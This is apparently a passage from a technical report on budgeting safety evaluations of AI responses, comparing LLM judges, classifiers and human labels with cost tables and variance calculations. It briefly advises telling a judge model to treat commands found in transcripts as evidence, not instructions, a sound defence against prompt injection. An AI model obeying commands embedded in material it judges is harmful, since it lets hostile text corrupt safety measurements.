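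The two methods work well together. For 10,000 transcripts, a tester could run state checks on all of them and have GPT-6.2 Sol judge a random 1,000 for careless behaviour. Judging the sample would cost about $200, compared with $2,015 for the full set. The tester should tell the judge, as Bai and colleagues did, to trust recorded actions over the agent's own account and to treat any commands in the transcript as evidence rather than instructions.

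Testers who ask a coding assistant to write these checks should read the code. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants planned sensible scoring criteria but then wrote programs that only counted keywords. Without specialist guidance, their evaluation code ran successfully 30% of the time. Running each check on one transcript known to be safe and one known to be unsafe would catch many of these faults.

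### Plans for $200, $5,000 and $50,000

These plans are for the common workload of a million responses, about 5% of them harmful. Their costs include evaluation at batch prices but not generation. Luna again has the SORRY-Bench judge's error rates, and Fable has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate, with errors independent of Luna's. A label from one ordinary rater costs $1. In the largest plan, a specialist's label costs $10, and 15% of double-labelled responses need a third rater.

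| | $200 plan | $5,000 plan | $50,000 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna reads | 100,000 random responses ($9) | Everything ($88) | Everything ($88) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 reads | Nothing | The 74,800 that Luna flags ($524) | Everything ($7,000) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra reads | Nothing | Nothing | The 55,700 on which Luna and Fable disagree ($390) |
| Ordinary human labels | 190 responses ($190) | 4,300 responses ($4,300) | 15,000 responses, at least two raters each ($32,250) |
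| Specialist labels | None | None | 1,000 responses ($10,000) |
| Total | $199 | $4,912 | $49,728 |
| Standard error of the overall rate | 1.1 points | 0.13 points | About 0.03 points |

The $200 plan would narrow the harmful rate to roughly 3% to 7%. Spending all $200 on human labels would give a standard error of 1.5 points, so the $9 for judging is well worth spending. Running Luna on everything would leave money for only 112 labels and raise the standard error back to 1.5 points, which makes sense only if the tester mainly wants to find rare failures. The $200 plan can't compare attack types, and it would measure Luna's recall only imprecisely. The labels would include about ten harmful responses, and if Luna caught nine, its true recall could be from 60% to 98%.

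In the $5,000 plan, 3,600 of the labels go to responses that Luna passed, because its misses are the main source of uncertainty. Another 400 go to responses that Luna flagged but Fable passed, and 300 to responses that both flagged. This gives an interval of about 4.7% to 5.3% for the overall rate. For each of ten equal groups, such as attack types, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, so the tester could detect only differences of more than a point between groups.

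Replacing Fable with 520 more labels would raise the overall standard error only to 0.16 points. The better reason to pay for Fable is its list of about 42,800 confirmed failures, nearly all real. The plan could still miss a whole kind of failure. If Luna passes every example of that kind and none turns up in the 3,600 labels, the workload could still contain about 770 of them.

With $50,000, the random error in the overall rate becomes smaller than the likely disagreement over what counts as harmful, so the labels are more useful for measuring the rate in smaller groups. With 15 equal groups, each group's rate would have a standard error of about 0.1 to 0.2 points, depending on how many mistakes the judges share. The tester should use 9,000 of the labels on responses that both Luna and Fable passed. Even then, both judges and the sample could miss a kind of failure with fewer than about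 300 examples. The specialist labels should go to subjects such as biology, where ordinary raters may not recognise dangerous information. None of the plans can show how the model would respond to prompts outside the test.

### A better judge or more responses

A tester with money left over can buy a better judge, more prompts, more responses to the same prompts, or more labels. The best choice depends on which error is largest. If a test has P prompts and K responses to each, the variance of its estimated rate is

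variance = B/P + W/(P × K)

where B is the variation in the harmful rate between prompts and W is the average variation between responses to the same prompt. More responses per prompt reduce only the second term.

Suppose one prompt in ten produces harmful responses half of the time and the others never do. The overall rate is 5%, B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. With 1,000 prompts and ten responses to each, the standard error is 0.50 percentage points. Collecting 100 responses to each prompt would lower it only to 0.48. Collecting one response to each of 10,000 different prompts would lower it to 0.22, with the same total number of responses as the original design.

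For the 1,000-prompt test, upgrading the judge from Luna to Fable costs an extra $138. The table shows what else that money could buy if GPT-6 Sol is the model under test, ignoring the cost of writing prompts.

| How the tester spends $138 | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra: Luna's raw verdicts | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Fable's raw verdicts instead | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 16,000 more responses, each to a new prompt | 2.5 | 0.2 |
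| 138 human labels to correct Luna | About 0 | 1.4 |

The labels are the best purchase because they correct a bias that neither Fable nor a larger test would fix. Once the tester has enough labels to do that, new prompts are usually the next best purchase.

Repeated responses are more useful for finding failures. A prompt that produces a harmful response 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. However, over 100 attempts, Luna would wrongly flag at least one response for 96% of harmless prompts. If Fable had to confirm each flag, that share would fall to about 6%. A second judge is therefore worth paying for when the number of attempts increases greatly.

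### Do small judges make classifiers unnecessary?

The argument for replacing classifiers with small LLM judges starts with their falling price. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% on 30 July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), and GPT-6 Luna later cut the cost of the common workload by another half.

In October, OpenAI made the Decisions API, a version of Luna for questions with a limited set of answers, generally available. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, according to IT之家's *基于GPT-6 Luna，OpenAI宣布全面开放决策API* (2026). At the same prompt length, the common workload would cost $150 instead of $175. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) explains that the API can return the probability that a condition is true, so a tester can set a threshold as with a classifier. One request can contain up to 400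 questions, enough for a separate question about each category in a long list of harms. Testers can add a category by writing another question, without retraining a model.

Classifiers are still faster. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the new service is up to ten times as fast as an ordinary call to Luna. If an ordinary call takes a second, the new service would take about 100 milliseconds at best, compared with 4 milliseconds for the small encoder that Jeon and colleagues timed. The difference doesn't matter for an offline test and may be acceptable for a chatbot. The software company Datadog already uses the service to score the risk of commands written by agents. At ten million replies a day, the encoder would also save about $1,250 a day.

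Data privacy and stable versions, often given as reasons to use a classifier, are reasons to run any type of model locally. OpenAI can process requests in the US or EU, which may satisfy a rule about where data goes but not a rule against sharing it. Hosted models can also change without notice, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful material to proprietary models for judging frequently led to account suspensions. A tester can avoid these problems by downloading an encoder classifier, an LLM judge, or a guard model that reads a written policy.

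LLM judges are better for most new or unusual harms, because they can follow a written description. A classifier may do better on a specialised task with good labels, such as recognising toxin-like proteins. The evidence is mixed for ordinary harmful text, since Jeon and colleagues' encoders beat some prompted judges and lost to others. The researchers recommend using encoders as a first filter and LLM judges for harder cases. The judges they tested ran on older models, so the results may underestimate today's small judges.

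The evidence for the new service's accuracy is much weaker. Box, a document storage company, found it as accurate as Luna's ordinary interface and about five times as fast, but tested it on only 30 insurance certificates. For an offline test of a few million responses, a small judge is still the better first choice because it is cheap and needs no training. An operator that already runs an accurate classifier on live traffic has little reason to replace it until the judge does better on the operator's own labelled replies.
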